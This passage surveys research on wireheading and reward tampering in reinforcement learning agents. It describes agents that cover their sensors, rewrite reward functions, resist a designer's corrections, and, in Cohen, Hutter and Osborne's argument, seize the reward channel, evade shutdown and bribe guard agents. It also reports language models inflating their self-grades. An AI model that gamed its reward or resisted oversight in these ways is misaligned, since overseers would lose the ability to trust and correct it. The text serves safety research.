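The search found several local optima, and de Blanc reports the best result from ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc, says it would take too much computation for large models, and assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change.

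The method can also go wrong if the old model was wrong about a sensor. Suppose the cleaning robot first believes that its sensor always shows the floor's true condition, and then learns that the sensor can be covered. Its new model has an extra state, a dirty floor under a covered sensor, in which the reading is 1. In the old model, the only state with a reading of 1 was a clean floor. A translation that preserves the readings exactly must therefore map the covered, dirty floor to "clean". With the translated utility, the robot would value covering the sensor as much as cleaning the room.

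### Replies to the matching problem

Hibbard replies that designers don't need a utility function that works in every environment, because they know enough about the physical world to make valid assumptions and write flexible specifications. Programs can already learn to recognise people and objects from descriptions and images. Humans seem to do the same by learning a model of the world and then attaching their motives to parts of it, such as their mothers.

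He argues that the alternatives need assumptions too. Without any knowledge of the environment, a designer can't tell which observations an agent should try to bring about. A reward input seems to avoid this problem only if the environment sends rewards that accurately reflect what the agent should do. Hibbard considers that to be significant knowledge about the environment already.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give a different reply in *Embedded Agency*. They suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs. Because people don't define their values in terms of fundamental physics, they can keep them when their theory of physics changes. An agent that defined a clean floor at this level could adopt quantum mechanics and keep cleaning. Demski and Garrabrant would still like to know what happens to values if the high-level model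 itself changes radically.

They are less optimistic about recognition. An agent that is learning what humans want has to identify humans in the world, and they warn that merely decent statistical recognition could lead back to wireheading. A recogniser may be right about almost every floor it has seen, but an agent that maximises its output will look for whatever the recogniser rates highest, which could be a photograph. The designer has then replaced the sensor with a recogniser inside the model, and the robot has a reason to fool it.

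This makes Hibbard's reply more convincing for ordinary tasks than for an agent that searches as widely as AIXI. A specification that works for every plan a person would think of may still fail on the plan such an agent prefers.

### Agents inside the world

The agents so far are all separate from the environment. Even Mennen's utility function, which can inspect the whole world, takes the agent's actions as a separate input. A real robot's processor is part of its environment and can be damaged by it. In the delusion-box paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment overwrite the agent's code, but a separate computer still ran that code.

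Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove that computer, so that the environment itself runs the agent. Designers choose an initial program $\pi_1$, up to some maximum length, and place it in the world. From then on, $\pi_t$ is whatever the world has made of that program at step $t$. The designers choose the $\pi_1$ with the highest value, where

$$V(\pi_1\ldots\pi_{t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_1\ldots\pi_{t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_1\ldots\pi_t)+V(\pi_1\ldots\pi_t)\big]$$

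Here $\rho$ is the designers' best estimate of how the universe behaves, and $\gamma_t$ is the discount. This looks like the earlier planning recursion, but it has no percepts and no maximum over actions. $\rho$ also predicts whatever the agent later decides, so the only choice is which $\pi_1$ the designers pick.

The formula has no reward input either. Orseau and Ring illustrate it with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent is a patch of cells, and its utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Other patterns drift in from outside and can destroy the heart, so the best initial program may have to learn about and avoid them. The designers can also define $\pi_t$ to cover the entire environment after the first step, and could then value, for example, the total number of live cells.

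The best program doesn't need to contain the utility function. If the utility function counts the steps on which the floor is clean, the best program might sweep in a fixed pattern without representing cleanliness at all. The designers then have to solve the matching problem themselves, by finding the floor in their own model, $\rho$, before they switch the robot on.

Orseau and Ring also show that once the environment contains a reward learner's code, the learner can no longer do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any such learner, some environment gives it a reward of 0 forever and gives every other agent a reward of 1.

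Demski and Garrabrant object that this definition relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to put in it. They want a theory of how an agent should reason from inside its environment. Such an agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. The lack of clear channels is a problem for AIXI in particular, because its definition has to specify which part of the input is the reward. In a physical robot, the reward might be the evaluator's button press, the current in a wire or a number in memory.

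An embedded agent also has to reason about its own future versions, which can lead to paradoxes. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this problem in Orseau and Ring's setting, in a working paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced in *New paper* (2014). They found that some naive approaches based on formal logic allow an agent to put off an important task forever, because at every step it trusts a later version of itself to do it.

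An agent can be part of the world it models and still have a reward input. Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agent considers whole *universes*, which are programs or distributions that generate both its percepts and its own actions. As it acts, it learns about itself as well as about its surroundings. But each percept is still an observation together with a reward between 0 and 1, and Meulemans and colleagues define the value of a universe $\lambda$ as the expected discounted sum of those rewards:

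$$V_\lambda=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}r(x_k)\Big]$$

Placing the agent inside the world and removing the reward input are therefore separate steps, and designers can take either one without the other:

| | Value comes from a reward input | Value comes from a utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Agent outside the environment | AIXI | Dewey's, Hibbard's and Mennen's agents |
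| Agent inside the environment | Meulemans and colleagues' agent | Orseau and Ring's agent |

Embedding can change what a reward agent does. Suppose two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both refuse. If only one refuses, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed always does better by refusing. Meulemans and colleagues' agent takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, so it compares 0.6 with 0.2 and cooperates.

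It doesn't change what the agent values. If the cleaning robot lived forever and used this formula, cleaning would be worth 0.9. Covering the sensor would give no reward on the first step and 1 on every later step, which is worth $\gamma$. A robot that knew it was part of the room would still cover its sensor whenever $\gamma$ was above 0.9.

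## Reward as evidence: value reinforcement learning and corrupted reward channels

A reward input is easy to provide, but it gives the cleaning robot a reason to cover its sensor. A world utility can stop the robot from doing this but is hard to specify. Everitt and Hutter designed *value reinforcement learning* to keep the convenience of rewards without the wireheading. The agent still receives rewards but treats them as evidence about an unknown utility function. It is a version of Dewey's value learner, with rewards as the evidence.

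### From target to evidence

The agent takes a single action $a$, which leads to a state $s$. An evaluator with the true utility function $u^*$ sees the state and sends an *inner reward*, $\check r=u^*(s)$. What the agent receives is

$$r=d_s(\check r)$$

where $d_s$ is a *delusion function* that belongs to the state. If the sensor works, $d_s$ passes the inner reward through unchanged. If the agent has covered the sensor, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the evaluator sent. Ring and Orseau's delusion box could rewrite the whole percept, but here only the reward can change.

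The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ predicts events, including the reward the agent will observe. $C$ concerns value and starts as a prior $C(u)$ over candidate utility functions. When the agent observes reward $r$ in state $s$, it discards every candidate that assigns a value other than $r$ to $s$. The remaining candidates keep their relative weights, which gives the updated belief $C(u\mid s,r)$.

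The values that a reward maximiser and a value reinforcement learner assign to an action are

$$V_{\text{reward}}(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\;r$$

$$V_{\text{evidence}}(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

Everitt and Hutter prove that these two values are always equal. After a reward of $r$, every remaining candidate has $u(s)=r$, so their average is also $r$. Treating reward as evidence therefore changes nothing by itself, because the agent assumes the reward it observes is the one the evaluator sent.

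Their example is a chess agent that can either keep the game level or lose, and can also set its own sensor. It has two candidate utility functions. A level game is worth 0 under both, but a loss is worth −1 under the first and 1 under the second. The agent gives the first a probability of 2/3. If it loses on purpose and makes the sensor report 1, only the second candidate fits the reading. The agent would then believe it was supposed to lose, so it values this plan at 1 and carries it out.

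### The constraint and the theorem

The chess agent's two sets of beliefs disagree about the rigged sensor. According to $B$, the sensor is certain to report 1. According to $C$, there is only a 1/3 chance that a loss is worth 1. Everitt and Hutter use this kind of disagreement to rule out tampering. The agent may take an action only if, for every state $s$ the action could lead to and every reward $r$,

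$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

where $C(r\mid s)$ is the total weight of the candidates that assign $r$ to $s$. They call these actions *consistency preserving*. They also assume that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor works, so the constraint allows any action that is certain to leave the sensor working.

The theorem is that, for the allowed actions, the value reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$$

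The proof takes two steps. The constraint lets us replace $B(r\mid s)$ with $C(r\mid s)$ in the second value formula. Bayes' rule then implies that the updated beliefs, averaged over the rewards the agent might see, equal the prior:

$$\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=C(u)$$

The value no longer includes the observed reward, so the agent gains nothing by changing that reward. The chess agent now values a loss at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 and a level game at 0, so it keeps the game level.

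The averaging condition is a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. It still allows the agent to learn. Opening a fridge can show someone whether there is milk inside, but deciding to open it isn't evidence either way.

A designer could drop the constraint and build an agent that maximises the reduced formula directly. But over many steps, that agent would never learn if $C$ stayed fixed. If the designer updated $C$ after each reward, the agent would maximise a different function at each step and have a reason to stop its later selves from learning.

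### The cleaning robot as a value learner

Suppose the cleaning robot can act only once. Its owner probably wants a clean floor, but there is a 20% chance that the marks on the floor are a chalk drawing the owner wants to keep. The first candidate utility function is 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a marked one, and the second is the reverse. Cleaning works with probability 0.9. If the robot covers the sensor, the sensor reads 1 and the marks stay.

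| Agent | Clean | Do nothing | Cover the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | 0.74 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Value learner without the constraint | 0.74 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Value learner with the constraint | 0.74 | 0.2 | not allowed |
| Value learner that knows what the cover does | 0.74 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Without the constraint, the value-learning robot treats the covered sensor's reading of 1 as accurate and concludes that the owner wanted to keep the drawing. The constraint rules out covering the sensor because the robot is certain the covered sensor will read 1, while its candidates give a marked floor only a 20% chance of being worth 1.

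The agent in the last row doesn't need the constraint. It knows that a covered sensor reads 1 whatever the owner wants, so the reading is equally likely under both candidates and the odds stay at 80 to 20. The agent also places no value on the reading itself, so covering the sensor has the same value as doing nothing.

This design requires the designer to specify how the inner reward turns into the observed one in every state, which Everitt and Hutter fear is too hard in most cases. The constraint avoids the problem because the agent only has to compare two predictions about reward.

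### What the constraint costs

The designer must still supply a prior $C$ over utility functions that agrees with the agent's predictions whenever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few states in which the sensor certainly works and calculating $C$ from the agent's predictions there. In a toy model with 20 states, ten candidate utility functions and rewards from −3 to 3, two well-chosen states were enough to recover $C$. The reward maximiser always chose a state whose delusion function returned 3. Under most settings, the value learner was allowed only actions that left the sensor alone. Because the agent could go straight to any state, the experiment checks the mathematics more than it tests the design.

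The constraint is also very strict, because it applies to every state an action might lead to, however unlikely. If there is one chance in a million that the robot will knock a cloth over its sensor while cleaning, it isn't allowed to clean. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one action is allowed, but an agent with a prior as broad as AIXI's might have none, since it would give some probability to a broken sensor after any action. They ask whether a weaker constraint, which holds only on average over states, would be enough.

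Another risk is that one of the candidate utility functions may value a state at whatever the sensor reports. This function fits every reward the agent could receive, so no observation is evidence against it, and it directly favours tampering. Everitt and Hutter's theorem rules out an incentive to manipulate evidence, but not candidates like this one. They consider allowing only functions that ignore the state of the sensor, and also suggest that harmful candidates may have too little weight to matter.

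The theorem covers a single action and a single reward. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) covers agents that choose actions based on their whole history. It describes sources of misalignment, including wireheading, and ways to remove each.

### When the channel is already corrupt

Everitt and Hutter assume that the reward is accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues drop this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). One of their examples is a house robot that steps into the shower, short-circuits its reward sensor and receives the maximum reward. Another is a real agent that was trained on a boat-racing game and circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets, losing every race.

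In their model, the agent sees which state it is in, and each state has a true reward $\dot r(s)$ between 0 and 1. The agent observes only

$$\hat r(s)=c_s(\dot r(s))$$

where $c_s$ is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. They measure performance by *regret*, the amount of true reward an agent misses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" first proves an impossibility theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which the true reward of state $s$ is $1-\dot r(s)$ instead of $\dot r(s)$ and the corruption function cancels the change, so the observed rewards are identical. An agent can't tell the two apart and behaves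 the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two environments therefore add up to the number of steps, so a policy that earns more in one must earn less in the other.

For example, suppose a robot has 100 steps to divide between showering and baking. In two possible environments, it observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These are the true rewards in the first environment, but the true rewards are swapped in the second. If the robot spends $k$ steps in the shower, its true reward is $k$ in the first and $100-k$ in the second. Its regret is therefore at least 50 in one of them, and the worst policy has a regret of 100.

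Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because nothing connects the observed reward to the true one. Without some assumption about how the two are related, an agent can't even learn what the evaluator wants. The forum post *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* similarly concludes that rewards the agent can't perceive at all are learnable only under certain assumptions about the reward function.

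"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" then makes the problem much easier by assuming that only a limited number of states are corrupt, that high true rewards are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. It compares a reward maximiser with an agent that maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. Both can still do almost as badly as possible. With 100 states that might be corrupt, each can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 per step in the worst case.

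The evidence agent fails because it cannot find out which states are corrupt. After visiting every state, it settles on the one that seems best given its prior. In another environment with the same observed rewards, that state has the lowest true reward, and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1.

This result is compatible with the theorem about value reinforcement learning, which concerns what an agent expects to gain from interfering with a working sensor. The new result concerns sensors that already misreport in some places. A robot with no incentive to cover its sensor can still stay indefinitely in the shower, where the sensor misreports its reward.

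### Richer data about value

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the reward observed in the shower is inflated, no other observation can contradict it. Everitt and colleagues therefore study *decoupled* feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive information about the value of another.

Suppose at most one of two rooms is corrupt. A robot observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the hall. These could be the true rewards, or both could be 0 because the hall is corrupt, or both could be 1 because the kitchen is. Now suppose the robot can ask about both rooms from each room, and the answers are always 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the hall. These answers could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt, so the robot knows the true rewards.

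The general theorem allows up to $q$ corrupt states. An agent can learn the true reward of every state in finite expected time if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case, at most $q$ of the observations are wrong, so a majority vote gives the true reward. With five corrupt states, observing from 11 states is enough. When this condition holds, the evidence agent's regret per step falls to zero in the long run. A standard reward input lets the agent observe each state's reward only from that state, so it meets the condition only if no state is corrupt.

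They consider three sources of decoupled feedback:

- Stories can describe almost any situation, and an agent can hear them in many places.
- A person can evaluate situations carefully while the agent is back in a laboratory with a reliable channel.
- An agent can watch a person act, but this mostly reveals the value of states close to the current one, so there may be too few viewpoints.

The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state it is asking about. This assumption fails if a supervisor misjudges showers, because the supervisor would give the same wrong answer in every room and a majority vote would also be wrong. The model also assumes that the agent always knows its true state and can't change the corruption function. An agent that builds a delusion box around itself violates both of these assumptions, and Everitt and colleagues leave that case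 open.

More ordinary data can help if corruption is occasional. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) analyses a learner that tolerates rewards altered by an adversary, provided that, on average, only a limited fraction of the observations for each state and action are corrupt. Repeated visits then reveal the usual reward. They wouldn't help if a sensor were covered, because it would give the wrong reading every time.

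### Choosing at random among high rewards

If richer data aren't available, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent should stop aiming for the highest reward. A *quantilising* agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ and stays there. If many states have high rewards and few are corrupt, it will probably pick a good one. Under the same easy conditions that defeated the other two agents, its regret per step is at most

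$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

when $\delta$ is $1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, this is about 0.06.

They tested this in a grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Empty tiles gave 0.1. They compared the quantilising agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns how much reward follows each action. The table shows the average true reward per step after a million steps, over 100 runs.

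| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning with softmax (more random) | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, $\delta=0.8$ | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning observed an average reward of about 0.92 in every case, because it spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. With four goals, the quantilising agent observed about the same reward, but most of it was true reward. Its results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39 for four goals, because a run that picked the corrupt tile earned almost no true reward.

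Choosing at random, with equal probability, among four goal tiles and one corrupt tile would earn 0.72 on average, which is close to the results in the last column. With one goal tile, the average would be 0.45. The agents with the two higher thresholds earned far less than this, and the set-up doesn't explain why. The regret bound doesn't apply to the grid either, because most of its tiles have low rewards.

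Choosing actions at random isn't enough. If many actions lead to the corrupt state and only one leads to a good state, an agent that picks random actions will usually end up in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent picks randomly between the two states, so it has an even chance of ending up in the good one.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates two forms of tampering that the word "wireheading" often covers. A reward usually comes from a program, the *reward function*, which turns information about the world into a number. An agent can tamper with the program or with the program's input. The cleaning robot tampers with the input when it covers its sensor. It would tamper with the function if it rewrote the program to output 1 for every reading.

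To deal with the first problem, they use an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for machines that can rewrite their own code. When the agent plans, it imagines future states and scores them with the reward function it has *now*. If $\theta_t$ stands for the version of the reward function in use at step $t$, then an agent choosing at step $k$ replaces the first sum below with the second:

$$\sum_{t>k}R(s_t;\theta_t)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(s_t;\theta_k)$$

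A future in which the program always outputs 1 is no longer attractive, because the current program still gives a dirty floor a 0.

This leaves open whether the agent foresees how a changed function would affect its later choices. The *realistic* agent from the earlier work on self-modification foresees this, while the *ignorant* agent doesn't. Everitt and colleagues compare the two in a small grid where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The function changes to the right one if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles.

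| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | changes the function to reward both, then collects both |
| Current function, realistic | avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignorant | doesn't avoid the user or use the tiles, and collects diamonds |
| Learns the intended function from the user | goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

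The realistic agent resists the designer's corrections, as any agent that protects its goal would. The ignorant agent does not see the function as affecting its plans, so it accepts corrections and has no reason to protect the function from accidents. In its summary of the earlier self-modification results, *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes this indifference as a risk, since the agent may modify itself anyway.

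The last agent in the table resembles a value reinforcement learner. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative. That is mostly desirable, but it could include forcibly interrogating the user. As with Dewey's value learner, the designer also has to specify how the feedback depends on what the user wants.

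To avoid that requirement, they describe an agent that predicts what its reward function *would have become* if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, that policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the function to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. It has to be good at predicting events that never happened, and it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the harmless policy.

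All these results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

### Tampering with the input

Judging the future by the current reward function doesn't stop the cleaning robot from covering its sensor. The table compares three ways to score its plans over a 20-step lifetime. In the last plan, the robot spends the first step rewriting its program to output 1 from then on, and does no cleaning.

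| What the robot adds up | Clean | Cover the sensor | Rewrite the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards it will receive | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Current function applied to future readings | 18 | 19 | 0 |
| Current function applied to beliefs about the floor | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The current reward function gives full marks to a reading of 1, even if the robot expects a cover to produce that reading. The last row follows Hibbard's approach, which works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that stores 90% confidence in one of two states as (0.9, 0.1). If a later model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), the old reward function will favour the opposite behaviour. They therefore have the agent judge future situations with both its current model and its current reward function.

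In principle, a reward function that depends on the whole history could also solve the problem, by giving reward only while the agent follows a deterministic policy that does the job reliably. Everitt and colleagues admit that this has little practical use, because a designer who could specify the policy might as well program it directly.

They conclude that, under their assumptions, combining these methods gives an agent no reason to tamper with either the reward function or its input. The combination doesn't produce a good reward function, so if the current function rewards rocks and nobody corrects it, the agent will collect rocks.

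### Tests of the incentive and the remedy

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that the optimal policy always tampers, whatever the discount, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, some action gives an observed reward of 1 in every state, and the expected reward of honest work never exceeds some number below 1. The cleaning robot doesn't use the cover when it has few steps left only because putting it on takes a step. If the cover worked at once, the robot would use it even with one step left. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related result for an action that fixes all future rewards, and shows that the argument also works for agents that act on histories.

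Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and grade their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. When its own grade was the reward, Llama's reward on a summarisation task rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 with external rewards. Grades on summarisation exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they were used as the reward, and by about 0.55 when they weren't.

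The comparison isolates the effect of controlling the reward, because the models graded themselves in both conditions. But tampering was very easy, since the models only had to output a high number. The remaining gap of 0.55 shows that a self-assessment can be badly wrong even when the agent isn't rewarded for inflating it.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) also turns the idea of judging changes by current values into a working algorithm. The algorithm first trains an estimate of how good a policy is on experience that contains no tampering. When a new experience has an unexpected reward, the algorithm trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without it. It scores both copies with the current estimate and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

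In four grid environments and three simulated robot tasks, the standard algorithms learned to exploit faulty rewards. The new method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. One robot task gave a mechanical arm a single bonus of 50 if it held its tip in a small region for 15 frames, although doing so was unrelated to the task.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimate is always within $\epsilon$ of a policy's true value, accepting an experience never leaves the agent more than $2\epsilon$ worse off than ignoring it. Nothing guarantees that $\epsilon$ is small. For the grids, they collected the initial experience in versions where tampering was impossible. For the robot tasks, random behaviour was enough, because it rarely triggered the faulty reward.

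One of the grids contains a bucket that makes every tomato plant look watered, much like a cover on the cleaning robot's sensor. For this task, Opryshko and colleagues had the algorithm score the two copies using a model of the environment without the illusion. That model helped with the part of the problem that evaluation by the current reward function doesn't solve.

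## Do reward-driven agents seize the reward channel? The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

These remedies are needed only if capable agents would otherwise interfere with their reward channels. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that they would. Ring and Orseau had assumed that the agent already believed in the delusion box, and the cleaning robot knew from the start what its cover would do. Cohen and colleagues instead start with an agent that doesn't know what its reward measures. They argue that it has a reason to find out, and that the way to do so is to interfere with the reward channel.

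### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen explained the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. Suppose someone has a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, so there is no risk of measuring the wrong thing. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

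At least two hypotheses explain the rewards the agent has received so far. The *distal* hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that it is the number the camera sees. An agent sure of the distal hypothesis would try to improve the world, while one sure of the proximal hypothesis would try to control what the camera sees.

If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always been equal. Both hypotheses then give the history $h$ the same probability, and by Bayes' rule their relative weights stay where they started:

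$$\frac{P(\text{distal}\mid h)}{P(\text{proximal}\mid h)}=\frac{P(\text{distal})}{P(\text{proximal})}\cdot\frac{P(h\mid\text{distal})}{P(h\mid\text{proximal})}=\frac{P(\text{distal})}{P(\text{proximal})}$$

A million more steps of normal operation wouldn't change this ratio.

The agent could put a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. If the reward matches the number on the paper, the distal hypothesis is wrong. It will match, because the agent's hardware gets its number from the camera. The same kind of test can't count against the proximal hypothesis. As Cohen and colleagues put it, the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied us, and "no observation can refute that".

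Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for this behaviour because it suggests that a more careful designer could have avoided the problem. The box already specifies the goal perfectly, but its number still has to reach the agent through a physical channel.

### The six assumptions

The argument assumes six things about a sufficiently advanced agent and its situation:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first few attempts at each game to guess what earns reward and check its guesses.
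2. It plans rationally under uncertainty. Like AIXI, it runs a test when the information is likely to raise its later rewards.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. The test costs little compared with what the agent could gain from it.
5. Some course of action would give the agent lasting control of its reward. Cohen thinks this is probable if the agent can act in enough different ways.
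6. It can beat less capable opponents at any game it is possible to win. Here the opponents are the people who would try to stop it.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will run the test and adopt the proximal hypothesis, and the last two imply that it can act on what it has learned.

Cohen expects such an agent to try to take over the world, because if people saw it tampering on a smaller scale, they would switch it off. Even with its reward at the maximum, it would gain a little by making interruptions less likely. It would build a defence against comets, for example, if that cut the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as a competition for energy that people would lose, leaving them none to grow food.

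This argument is about likely behaviour. Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that the argument turns uncertainty about the future into uncertainty about the assumptions. The fifth and sixth assumptions concern what the agent can do, so an agent could have good reason to seize its reward channel and still fail.

### Why a test pays for the cleaning robot

Suppose the cleaning robot now receives a reward as well as a sensor reading. It considers two hypotheses equally likely: the reward depends on the state of the room, or it depends on the reading. The sensor has always been right so far, so the robot's experience fits both hypotheses. The robot has 100 steps left.

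To find out, the robot covers the sensor at step 1 and checks its reward at step 2. If the reward is 1, it leaves the cover on. If the reward is 0, it spends step 3 removing the cover and cleans for the remaining 97 steps.

| Plan | If reward follows the reading | If reward follows the room | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean throughout | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Cover the sensor for good | 99 | 0 | 49.5 |
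| Cover it, look once, then decide | 99 | 87.3 | 93.15 |

The test costs 2.7 if the reward follows the room and gains 9 if it follows the reading, so the robot runs it.

Let $w$ be the robot's probability that the reward follows the reading. With a lifetime of $m$ steps, the test pays if

$$w(0.1m-1)>2.7(1-w),\quad\text{or}\quad w>\frac{27}{m+17}$$

At $m=100$, the robot runs the test when $w$ is above about 23%. If it couldn't remove the cover again, it would have to be about 91% sure before using the cover. At even odds, the test is worthwhile for any lifetime over 37 steps.

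### Priors that favour the intended hypothesis

Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for a chess program. The hypothesis "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than "I am on a planet with a computer that simulates chess and rewards me when it records a win". A program that can only move pieces would also struggle to test the longer hypothesis.

The cleaning robot example shows how strong such a bias has to be. Under the universal prior, if the reading hypothesis is $d$ bits longer than the room hypothesis, $w=1/(1+2^d)$, and the test is worth running only if $m$ is above $27\cdot 2^d+10$.

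| Extra bits in the reading hypothesis | Steps the robot must have left before a test pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 37 |
| 10 | about 28,000 |
| 20 | about 28 million |
| 50 | about $3\times10^{16}$ |

A bias of 50 bits would therefore protect the sensor for longer than any real robot could last, but it is hard to make the bias favor the hypothesis that reward depends on the floor rather than on the reading. Cohen argues that if an agent already has to understand cameras and computers for its work, it needs very little extra to represent the idea that its reward comes from one. For the cleaning robot, the reading hypothesis may even be shorter, because the percept already includes the reading but not the floor.

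One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested that designers could teach the agent the difference by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to signal that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the proximal hypothesis would become "the number the camera sees, unless the button is pressed", which is only slightly longer. He thought more steps of this kind might eventually make it long enough, and wanted people to study the idea. But one short exception for the button covers every case in which the designers press it, so more examples of the same kind needn't make the hypothesis any longer.

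### What it costs to find out

An agent that counts reward only a few steps ahead has less to gain from a test. At even odds, a cleaning robot that counted reward over 37 steps or fewer would have no reason to run one. Cohen therefore considers short horizons a possible safeguard, but he warns that it matters how the designer enforces them. An agent that maximises reward over the next hour probably couldn't take over the world in that time, but it might be able to break the clock that ends the hour.

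People can also discourage a test by watching for it. Suppose the owner has a chance $q$ of noticing the cover at once and switching the robot off before it receives any reward. With 100 steps to live and even odds, the test is worth $(1-q)\times93.15$, which is above 90 only if $q$ is below about 3.4%. A longer life raises this limit only slightly, to at most about 5.3% at even odds, because the robot also has more cleaning rewards to lose.

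This protects the sensor only while the owner is likely to notice. Cohen also doubts that people could use other advanced agents as guards. If the guards maximise reward too, the agent can offer them maximum reward forever in return for their cooperation, so they have no reason to refuse. This argument assumes that the guards care only about reward.

An agent can also violate the second assumption by design. Cohen and Hutter developed a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst of several plausible hypotheses. For the cleaning robot, the worst case is 87.3 for the test and 90 for cleaning, so a pessimistic robot would clean and never find out what its reward depends on.

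### Turner's objection

Everything so far assumes that the agent chooses actions by how much reward it expects. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning generally doesn't produce such agents. AIXI receives reward as an input and maximises it by definition. In many trained systems, the reward goes to a training algorithm, which uses it to adjust the parameters of a neural network. The network need not receive the reward.

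REINFORCE is a simple algorithm of this type. After the policy $\pi_\theta$ takes action $a$ and the algorithm receives reward $R$, it changes the parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

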